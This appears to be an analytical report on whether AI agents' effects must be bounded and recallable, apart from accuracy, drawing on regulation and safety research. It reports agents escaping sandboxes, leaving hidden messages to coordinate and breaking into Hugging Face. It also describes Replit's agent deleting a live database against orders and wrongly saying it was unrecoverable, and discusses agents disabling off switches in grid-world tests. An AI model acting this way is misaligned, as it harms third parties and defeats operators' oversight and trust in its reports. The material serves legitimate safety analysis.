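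Operators cannot always close the internet connection. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, Anthropic notes, so there was no misconfiguration to correct. Any agent that needs the internet for its work is in a similar position, and its operator has to either limit what it does there or trust it.

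### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the most extensive of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's models escaped controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in internal cybersecurity tests got around these controls by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An unreleased research model was primarily responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

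The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the June alert to the company's own chronology:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **26 May** | An agent reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed such activity in late May, but those who led the July response did not grasp its significance |
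| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| **4 July** | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, removed the agents' messages as a side effect and resumed testing |
| **8 July** | Agents got back onto the internet and began leaving messages again | OpenAI did not yet recognise the wider problem |
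| **10–13 July** | Agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July |
| **19 July** | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and it made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

Containment requires both stopping the cause of the damage and repairing what it broke. OpenAI took almost eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access to begin stopping the tests. The repair in early July restored the service before whatever had broken it was stopped, and the agents were back the same day the rebuild was complete.

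The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had got into four accounts during the incident, each on a different service other than Hugging Face. Within OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, though the company says customer data and products were unaffected.

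Hugging Face could repair its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and the software it distributes was clean. If the agents had altered a popular model, everyone who downloaded it might have been affected, and Hugging Face could not have recalled those copies.

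Information was harder to recover. The agents had downloaded private code, and OpenAI reports that some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. Deleting that dataset's copy would not remove any copies people had already saved. The cleanup also involved people the agents may never have affected. As a precaution, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access keys and check their recent account activity. Similarly, people whose computers have a harmless worm must spend time finding out that it is harmless.

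Axios reports that on 19 July a different model, in a separate test, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed that material.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the intrusion. Many agents already had the answer but wrongly thought the test would also check how they had obtained it, so they continued for days. OpenAI found that none of this improved their scores.

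Some agents recognised that others were attacking real systems and refused to join in, and a few tried to prevent the transfer of private data. This did not protect Hugging Face, because other agents went ahead. If 500 agents each independently have a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. In reality the agents were not independent. One hesitated to attack an outside company, then proceeded after another agent told it to. Average behaviour across a group is therefore a poor guide to what the group will do when its members can share access and instructions.

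Better behaviour would still have made a large difference. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results suggest that hard limits are not the only safeguards that matter. But tests of dangerous abilities deliberately remove the other safeguards, so a developer running them needs containment that works even when the model behaves badly.

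OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call team had needed a reason to stop the test. Half an hour would have been soon enough for an intrusion that took days, but not for something that spread as fast as the Slammer worm.

Pan and colleagues treat the year's cybersecurity incidents as failures of containment as well as model mistakes. They distinguish four levels of failure: the route out of the test environment, the failure to stop, the unauthorised effects and the weak oversight. On that analysis, it is unhelpful to ask whether the model or the sandbox was to blame, since fixing either might have prevented the harm to Hugging Face.

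### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds software from users' descriptions, deleted a live database with records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product and had told the agent to make no further changes. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as an example of the gap between benchmark results and real use, because the agent's instructions had forbidden the deletion.

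The agent's behaviour was plainly wrong, and it got worse when Lemkin asked about recovery and the agent told him the data could not be restored. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. He also discovered the deletion quickly, because he was working with the agent at the time and it admitted what it had done when he questioned it.

Bounds had also failed, because only an instruction kept the agent's experiments away from the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. An agent that ignored its instructions in the same way would then damage only a test copy.

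Replit's agent disobeyed a direct order, yet Lemkin got his data back. Anthropic's research model stopped on its own, but the company it had broken into could not undo the intrusion. The difference had little to do with how well either agent behaved. Deleted records can be restored from a copy, and Replit had one that the agent had not destroyed. If the agent had also been able to erase that backup, the same disobedience could have left Lemkin without his data for good.

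## Which existing rules require limits or recall in addition to accuracy?

Several existing rules require limits on what an automated system can affect, or a way for people to stop it, even if the system is accurate. An American rule for stockbrokers is the clearest example. US defence policy and the European Union's AI Act also treat accuracy and control as separate requirements, although the relevant parts of the Act do not apply until the end of 2027. None of these rules requires a way to undo what a system has already done.

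### Limits on automated trading

Computer programs have sent orders to stock exchanges for decades, often faster than anyone could check them. In November 2010 the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted Rule 15c3-5 to control the risks. The rule, still in force, applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It covers their own trading and that of customers who use their connection.

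These firms need controls reasonably designed to block orders that "appear to be erroneous" before they reach the market. The controls must also block orders that exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds", whether or not anything is wrong with them. For example, if a broker gives a customer $10 million of credit and the customer's program tries to buy $12 million of shares, the broker must block the order, even if the program has never made a mistake and the customer wants the shares.

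The SEC's final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), also requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" rather than the customer's, with limited exceptions. Brokers can't opt out by accepting the risk themselves, because the rule is also meant to protect other traders and the stability of the financial system, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains.

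### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, began using new order-routing software. Its staff had failed to install the new code on one of eight servers, and the old code there kept sending orders after customers' requests had been met. That server sent more than four million erroneous orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost about $460 million.

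Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that could have warned them of the fault, but Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* reports that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in time. Knight kept sending orders while its technology staff looked for the fault. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

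Some of the failings the SEC identified at Knight Capital concerned accuracy, such as poor procedures for testing and installing code, and others concerned limits. Quimbee's summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to order entry, so orders did not stop automatically when the firm passed its capital thresholds. No automated control enforced the $2 million limit on the account that received the trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

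Knight had reviewed its controls before the incident, but according to the SEC, it mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, instead of considering what a malfunctioning order router might do. A firm can pass every check of this kind and still have no control over its largest risk. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

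Very little of the trading could be undone, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved the furthest. Exchanges cancel trades when the price is clearly erroneous, so a firm whose program bought far too many shares at ordinary prices could not have had those trades cancelled. Recall in this market covers only certain errors, while the limits on size also apply to correct orders.

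The Knight case shows how much a firm can lose when nothing enforces a limit, though it is not an example of an accurate program doing harm, because Knight's software was faulty. The $2 million limit, like the instruction that was supposed to keep Replit's agent away from live data, could not block any action.

One weakness of Rule 15c3-5 is that it lets each broker choose an "appropriate" threshold, although the SEC can punish a broker that sets its limit too high to be effective. In 2016 the SEC settled charges with Merrill Lynch over controls that had let erroneous orders disrupt the market at least 15 times. On one trading desk, the limit was 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. According to Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*, the SEC found that the firm had set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective".

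### Accuracy and oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest ordinary requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, biometrics and access to essential services. These requirements mainly bind providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name. Deployers, who use the systems in their work, also have duties. An agent that screens job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but one that updates a shop's prices would not.

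Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Since Article 8 requires high-risk systems to comply with both articles, a provider cannot make up for missing oversight with better accuracy.

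The wording of Article 14 also supports treating the two requirements as separate. Oversight is meant to reduce risks that arise even when people use a system for its intended purpose, particularly risks that persist after the system has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists accuracy among those requirements. The drafters therefore expected that a system might be accurate enough for Article 15 and still need someone who could stop it.

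The oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act sets no maximum time for a stop command to take effect and no general limit on how many people a system may affect before then. A system could send 50,000 rejection letters before receiving a stop command, even if it then halts safely within a second.

The closest Article 14 comes to requiring an undo function is its provision that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". A recruiter who spots a bad rejection could put the applicant back on the shortlist. But if the applicant has since taken another job, reversing the output does not restore the earlier situation.

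### What the Act means by recall

The AI Act uses "recall" in the sense of a product recall. Article 3 defines it as a measure to have a system returned to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Under Article 20, providers who have reason to think that a high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If a system has wrongly refused loans to 10,000 people, recalling it prevents further refusals but does not reverse those already made.

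Article 20 also applies only when a system does not comply with the requirements, which could be because it makes wrong decisions or because its stop button does not work. It would not apply to an accurate system that met every requirement, however many people the system's decisions affected.

Article 82 partly fills this gap. If a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, for example to health or fundamental rights, it must require the company responsible to remove that risk. But the authority has to identify the risk first, and it might not do so until the system has been in use for some time.

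None of the duties in Articles 14, 15 and 20 applied in December 2026. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The amendments are already in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

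### "Reliable" and "governable" in US defence policy

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and two of them roughly match the distinction between accuracy and control. The "reliable" principle requires AI to have well-defined uses and the department to test its safety, security and effectiveness within them. The "governable" principle requires the department to design AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and that people can disengage or deactivate if it shows "unintended behavior".

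Those last words tie the duty to provide an off switch to misbehaviour, so the principle does not expressly cover a system that behaves as intended while its effects spread too far. This may matter little in practice, since a switch that can turn off a misbehaving system can usually also turn off one that is working as intended.

Directive 3000.09 makes the principles binding on the Department of Defense when it develops weapons. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. Senior officials must verify that new autonomous weapons have this design before formal development begins. Some defensive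 systems are exempt from this review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need.

The time and area limits apply even if the weapon identifies every target correctly. A drone that has found only enemy tanks would still have to stop or ask its operator at the edge of its permitted area. But the directive sets no maximum time or distance. A commander who intended a weapon to search 1,000 square kilometres for a week could satisfy this provision, though the law of war might still prohibit the attack.

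The department treats the consequences of failure more flexibly. Weapons must be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", which the directive's glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks and their consequences "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. The requirement balances harm against military purpose, similar to proportionality.

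The department's definition of an unintended attack also includes unacceptable collateral damage. A missile that destroys the right tank but also flattens the school next door may therefore count as a failure. In effect, the department considers a weapon to work only if it also stays within some limits on harm.

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities or mines, the two kinds of weapon whose uncontrolled spread or duration has caused the most trouble. Its explicit limits on time and area are therefore missing where they might be most useful. Other rules still apply, including the law of war and, for many mines, treaty limits on how long they can stay active.

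### A new version of the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. An earlier Pentagon order implied that the department would reassess its existing restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

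The White House memorandum keeps the distinction between accuracy and control and applies it to more than weapons. The military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required without failure. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes, and to "take corrective action as needed". Control therefore covers what a system causes as well as how it behaves. But the memorandum does not specify how quickly anyone must be able to act, or whether corrective action includes repairing damage.

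The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. This protects soldiers from losing a system in the middle of an operation. It also means that a developer that discovers a dangerous fault has to persuade the government to turn the system off.

*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new directive should cover software that selects targets and commands weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. If the existing limits on time and area also applied to that software, they could restrict a whole operation instead of one drone at a time.

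Outsiders know little about how well the current limits work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. The department can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, because it is internal policy. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends that lawmakers put safeguards in the annual defence bill, which would make them harder to remove.

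### Government guidance on AI agents

Guidance specific to AI agents recommends limits more directly than any of these rules, but it is voluntary. The 2026 framework from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, first recommends that organisations "assess and bound the risks upfront". It advises them to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, run risky work, such as code execution, in a closed environment, and have a procedure for taking a malfunctioning agent offline.

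Under Singapore's framework, organisations should consider whether an agent's actions can be reversed when they judge how much harm it could do, along with factors such as the sensitivity of the data it can reach. They should also consider requiring human approval before an agent does something irreversible, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. The framework does not prohibit irreversible actions.

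The joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate is stricter in one respect, because it puts reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. An organisation that followed it could not justify weak limits by pointing to the time an agent saved. However, the agencies present this priority as a temporary response to current uncertainty. The guidance also advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

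This guidance covers many everyday agents to which none of the binding rules discussed here apply. For example, an agent that emails a kettle's new price to a million customers does not trade shares, make high-risk decisions or control weapons.

### Thresholds and balances

The broker's capital limit and the time and area limits on autonomous weapons are true thresholds, which good performance elsewhere cannot offset, and the AI Act's oversight requirement partly is:

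| Rule or guidance | Limits set in advance | Stopping | Undoing effects | Threshold or balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule 15c3-5** | Credit and capital limits | Automatic block on orders over the limit | Not required | Threshold, at a level the broker chooses |
| **EU AI Act** (from December 2027) | No general limit on reach | Stop button or similar, where proportionate | Overseers can reverse an output but not its consequences | Oversight is a threshold, but its extent depends on risk |
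| **Directive 3000.09** | Time and area | The weapon ends the attack or asks the operator | Not required | Threshold for time and area; balance for consequences of failure |
| **NSPM-11** | None specified | Corrective action "as needed" | Not specified | Separate requirement with no stated level |
| **Singapore's framework** | Tools, data and environment | Procedure for taking agents offline | A factor in assessing risk | Balance, voluntary |
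| **Australian-led guidance** | Restricted access | Part of risk containment | A priority over efficiency | Temporary priority, voluntary |

Even the true thresholds have levels that someone must choose. The broker sets the capital limit and the commander sets the area, and the effects limb of Article 51(4) similarly leaves open which limits a weapon must respect. Such a rule ensures that a limit exists and that accuracy cannot replace it, but it provides little protection if the limit is too high. The Merrill Lynch case suggests that such thresholds need a regulator who can challenge the chosen level.

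The binding rules mostly require limits and a means of stopping, probably because requiring recall would prohibit much of what they regulate. A seller may have spent the money before anyone tries to reverse a share trade, and nobody can reverse a missile strike. Limits can still keep irreversible effects small enough to bear. If Knight had enforced its $2 million limit, it would still have had to honour its first unwanted trades, but it could easily have afforded them.

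## Is containability a separate requirement, or part of acting correctly?

Containability should be a separate requirement when an agent could do grave harm that nobody could repair and that tests cannot rule out. It should be separate because tests cover only some cases, irreversible harm ends the chance to learn from it, and third parties bear effects they never accepted. For other tasks, containability is one quality among several, and higher accuracy can make up for some lack of it. The objections to a broader rule, under which every agent's effects must be containable, are strong enough to reject it.

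### Cases that nobody tested

An accuracy score measures how an agent performed on the tasks in the test. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a mistake, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But a rate just under that would still mean nearly 3,000 failures in a million tasks. This estimate also assumes that the million tasks resemble the test tasks.

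A limit on what the agent can do also covers tasks that nobody thought of. If a bank caps an agent's payments at £50 a day, the cap applies to a misread invoice, a fraudulent invoice, and a type of invoice that did not exist when the developer ran the tests. The developer has to know that the cap works, but does not have to predict what the agent will do.

People can be wrong about limits too. Anthropic's models broke into real companies because Anthropic had left open a connection it believed was closed. But there is usually less to check in a limit than in an agent's behaviour. A payment cap is one short rule in ordinary software, whereas an agent's behaviour may depend on any instruction or document it encounters.

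### Harm that ends the chance to learn

If people can reverse a mistake, they can find out what went wrong and choose differently next time. Economists have studied choices that can't be reversed. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that a society unsure how valuable its wild land will be should be slower to develop it if the development is irreversible. This is known as the irreversibility effect.

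Suppose that building on a valley is worth £60 million. Leaving it wild is worth either £100 million or £10 million, with equal chances, and biologists will know which in a year. The average is £55 million, so a government that had to choose now would do slightly better to build. If it waits for the biologists, it can keep the valley if the answer is £100 million and build if it is £10 million, which gives an average of (100 + 60)/2, or £80 million. That is £20 million more than building now, so waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than £20 million.

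The figures are invented, but the calculation uses plain averages, so it does not depend on the government disliking risk. The gain comes from keeping a choice open until better information arrives. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) call this gain option value and find that it is never negative under the assumptions of their model. They mention a wild relative of corn that was discovered in a remote part of Mexico due for development. The plant grows back every year without replanting, and they roughly estimate that a successful hybrid could save about $4 billion a year in the United States. Before the discovery, nobody could have counted that benefit when deciding what to do with the land.

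An operator who holds an agent's million emails for an hour before sending them gains the same kind of option. The delay has value only if someone might spot an error in that hour, since waiting provides no information if nobody looks at the emails.

Almost every action is irreversible in some respect, since nobody can get back the time it took. Fisher and Krutilla distinguish between irreversible changes by how hard their consequences are to offset. The extinction of a species is impossible to reverse and difficult to offset. A payment to the wrong supplier may also be impossible to reverse, but the payer can often recover the money in another way. The irreversibility effect therefore justifies extra caution, in an amount that depends on the case, but not a ban.

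### People who never agreed

The person who decides to trust an agent may bear little of the loss when it fails. Suppose a task gains its user 10 when the agent is right and causes losses of 80 when it is wrong, 10 to the user and 70 to strangers. The user comes out ahead on average if the agent is right more than half the time, but it has to be right more than about 89 per cent of the time for the total gains to exceed the total losses. The user and the strangers could therefore agree on the agent's accuracy but disagree about whether it should run.

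Making users liable for the whole loss would help only if the victims could find out who was responsible and the user could afford to pay. Limits set in advance, like those on American brokers, do not depend on either condition.

Lack of consent alone cannot rule out an action. A shop that cuts its prices affects a rival that never agreed to it, and few people would want to stop an agent from doing the same. Lack of consent is a much stronger objection when the action causes harms that people have a right not to suffer, such as the loss of their private data or damage to their computers.

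### What recall is worth

The same figures can show how containability and accuracy compare. An agent is right 90 per cent of the time, gains 10 when it is right and loses 80 when it is wrong. Its average value per task is:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1

Now suppose the operator can recall mistakes quickly enough to cut each loss to 5:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5

Without recall, the agent would need an accuracy *p* high enough that 10*p* − 80(1 − *p*) = 8.5, which gives 98.3 per cent.

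| | Without recall | With recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss from each mistake** | 80 | 5 |
| **Average value at 90% accuracy** | 1 | 8.5 |
| **Accuracy needed to break even** | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| **Accuracy needed for an average value of 8.5** | 98.3% | 90% |

This shows that containability needs a separate measure, because two agents with identical accuracy can differ more than eightfold in value. But it also counts against a fixed threshold for containability. An agent with 98.3 per cent accuracy and no recall is worth as much as one with 90 per cent accuracy and recall, so an operator who cares only about average value has no reason to insist on recall. Recall adds 75 × (1 − *p*) per task, which falls from 7.5 at 90 per cent accuracy to 0.75 at 99 per cent, and to zero for an agent that never makes a mistake.

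Recall also protects an operator who has overestimated an agent's accuracy. Suppose tests suggest 98.3 per cent but the agent achieves only 90 per cent in real work. Without recall, its average value drops from 8.5 to 1. With recall, it drops only from 9.75 to 8.5.

### Would a correct agent limit its own effects?

One reply is that an agent that causes uncontrolled damage isn't acting correctly. People who ask a robot to carry a box across a room also want their vases left intact, even if they don't say so. An agent that fully understood them would consider before acting how far its effects might spread, so containability would be part of doing the job properly.

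Researchers have tried to build this kind of caution into agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Designers cannot list everything an agent should leave alone, so they subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation

The deviation is the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The number β sets the penalty's weight.

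Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. With a suitable penalty weight β, an agent will break the eggs it needs for an omelette, because the reward exceeds the penalty, but it won't break a vase just to cross a room a few seconds faster.

Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is based on which states of the world the agent can still bring about. The reachability of a state *s*, written *R*, is 1 if the agent is already there and closer to 0 the more steps it would take to get there. The deviation is the average loss of reachability across all states:

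deviation = average over *s* of max(*R*(from baseline to *s*) − *R*(from now to *s*), 0)

If the agent could easily have reached 100 states, and one action puts 20 of them permanently out of reach, the deviation is about 0.2. Breaking a hundred vases therefore gets a larger penalty than breaking one. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

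A badly chosen baseline can make a cautious agent meddle. In a simulated sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, and the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. In another test, the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted. The agent took a vase off a conveyor belt to earn a reward for saving it, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

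### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers often specify an agent's goal wrongly and correct it later. If the agent has already made an irreversible change that rules out the right goal, they write, "correction is futile". Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals:

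adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Here *R* is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do at another goal, *i*, from then on. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The other goals can be random because an action that breaks expensive factory equipment interferes with many possible goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. In one experiment, five random goals were enough to prevent the unwanted side effect.

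The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can do more than one that people have switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues compared the method with others in five simple grid worlds:

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
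| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase and then putting it back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. The version of relative reachability in the table counted only losses and used the baseline in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their design choices. Their own method failed the off-switch test when the agent had no model of its surroundings to look ahead with.

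These experiments show that an agent can learn some restraint without a list of forbidden side effects, but only in worlds with a few squares and objects. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in more complex worlds. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents and adjusted its weight automatically to keep bad outcomes near a chosen rate.

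Both methods penalize side effects, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for almost any damage. Too large a penalty, however, stops the agent from doing its task. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which put every other goal out of reach and incurred a penalty of λ. The agent could finish the task with a net reward of 0.33 when λ was 0.67, but it never finished when λ was above 1. A designer choosing λ therefore makes the same tradeoff between usefulness and containment as an operator choosing a sandbox.

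### Caution as a written rule

Companies that develop language models also include rules requiring this kind of caution in documents they train their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains two such rules, which users and developers cannot override. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added both in September 2025, as its models moved beyond chat into taking actions.

One rule requires the agent and user to agree on what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. For a business trip to London, they might agree that the agent will spend no more than $4,000 and finish all the bookings within 24 hours. Every agreement must include a shutdown timer, and any helper agents must work within the same limits.

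The other rule requires the agent to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. It should prefer steps it can easily reverse, and it should back up data before taking irreversible steps. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is less specific about side effects. In Anthropic's summary, Claude's first priority is not to undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI, which helps people stop or correct it. The document also lists a harm's severity, its reversibility and the number of people affected among the factors Claude should weigh against an action's benefits.

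An agent that followed these rules perfectly would often contain its own effects. But OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow its document, and that model behaviour alone cannot address every risk. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI uses to measure how well its models comply. The 2025 text also instructs models to treat side effects as real, even when a simulation seems likely, unless explicitly told otherwise. Nine months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, although tests of that kind run without some of the usual safeguards.

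A score for completed tasks does not measure containability, even if containability is considered part of correctness. An agent can also consider its effects carefully and still misjudge them, as Robert Morris did when he underestimated how fast his program would multiply. A payment cap does not depend on the agent's estimate of its effects. OpenAI wants the agreed limits recorded in a form that the surrounding software can check and enforce, so its approach does not rely on the model alone.

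The objection succeeds against one version of the claim. If people somehow knew that an agent would always judge the spread of its effects correctly, they would gain nothing by limiting it from outside. The case for a separate requirement depends on people not knowing this.

### Good actions that nobody can recall

Suppose a food safety agency's agent discovers that a brand of baby milk is contaminated, and publishes a warning. The agency wants as many parents as possible to read the warning, and cannot take it back once they have. A rule that agents may act only when people can bound and recall the effects would prohibit publishing the warning. It would also prohibit publishing a scientific result or reporting a crime.

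Waiting is unsafe because a baby might drink the milk in the meantime. The irreversibility effect favours waiting when waiting keeps every choice open, as it does in the valley, but it gives no general reason to wait when waiting can also do permanent harm.

The agency can still set some limits, such as letting the agent publish only on the agency's official website, only about products on a register, and only after a staff member has checked the test results. These limits make a false warning less likely and restrict the damage it could do, but the agency still could not take back a true warning.

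Recallability is therefore the wrong test for whether an agent may act. It is also a poor guide to severity, because, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, an action can do serious harm even if someone can compensate for it later. A sensible requirement would apply to grave harm that nobody can repair, but not to the many harmless or beneficial effects that nobody can recall.

### What limits cost

In the worked example, recall did not make the agent less useful, but real limits do. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, every agent completed fewer tasks under the strictest rules. Suppose that providing recall reduces the gain from each correct action. At 90 per cent accuracy, recall is worth having until the gain falls from 10 to about 1.7, but at 99.9 per cent accuracy it stops being worthwhile once the gain falls below about 9.92, a loss of less than 1 per cent. A requirement that ignored accuracy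 would therefore lose a lot of useful work if the agent was very reliable and its mistakes were tolerable.

Limits can also make people overconfident. If a sandbox blocks 90 per cent of an agent's harmful actions, but the operator feels safer and gives the agent 20 times as many risky tasks, the total harm doubles.

This is a good argument for testing limits and not relying on any single one. It isn't a reason to rely on accuracy instead, because accuracy can make people overconfident in the same way, as the looser supervision of Claude Mythos Preview suggests.

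### How far the law of war carries over

Article 51(4)'s rule on effects applies only to attacks, so it cannot settle whether containability is a separate requirement for ordinary agents, such as one that emails customers. Even for weapons, the rule does not require effects to stop at the target, so a company could not infer from it that every action its agent takes must be recallable.

The analogy with the law of war is too lenient in one respect, because proportionality lets a commander accept some civilian deaths. A company in peacetime may not kill bystanders for profit, so the limits on its agents may need to be tighter. The analogy is also too strict, because weapons are meant to destroy things and usually destroy more the further their effects spread, while a correct price or a useful warning may spread without doing any harm. Still, as with weapons, an agent's accuracy does not prove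 that anyone can limit its effects.

The closest civilian counterparts to weapons are agents for penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that such agents have "indeterminate impact". A traditional tool may be written for one flaw, so its author can privately warn the vulnerable product's maintainer and withhold the tool until a fix is ready. A general-purpose agent has a broad goal and a range of tools, and Happe and colleagues compare building one to teaching a student. Its author cannot warn the people it might affect, because nobody knows in advance who they will be.

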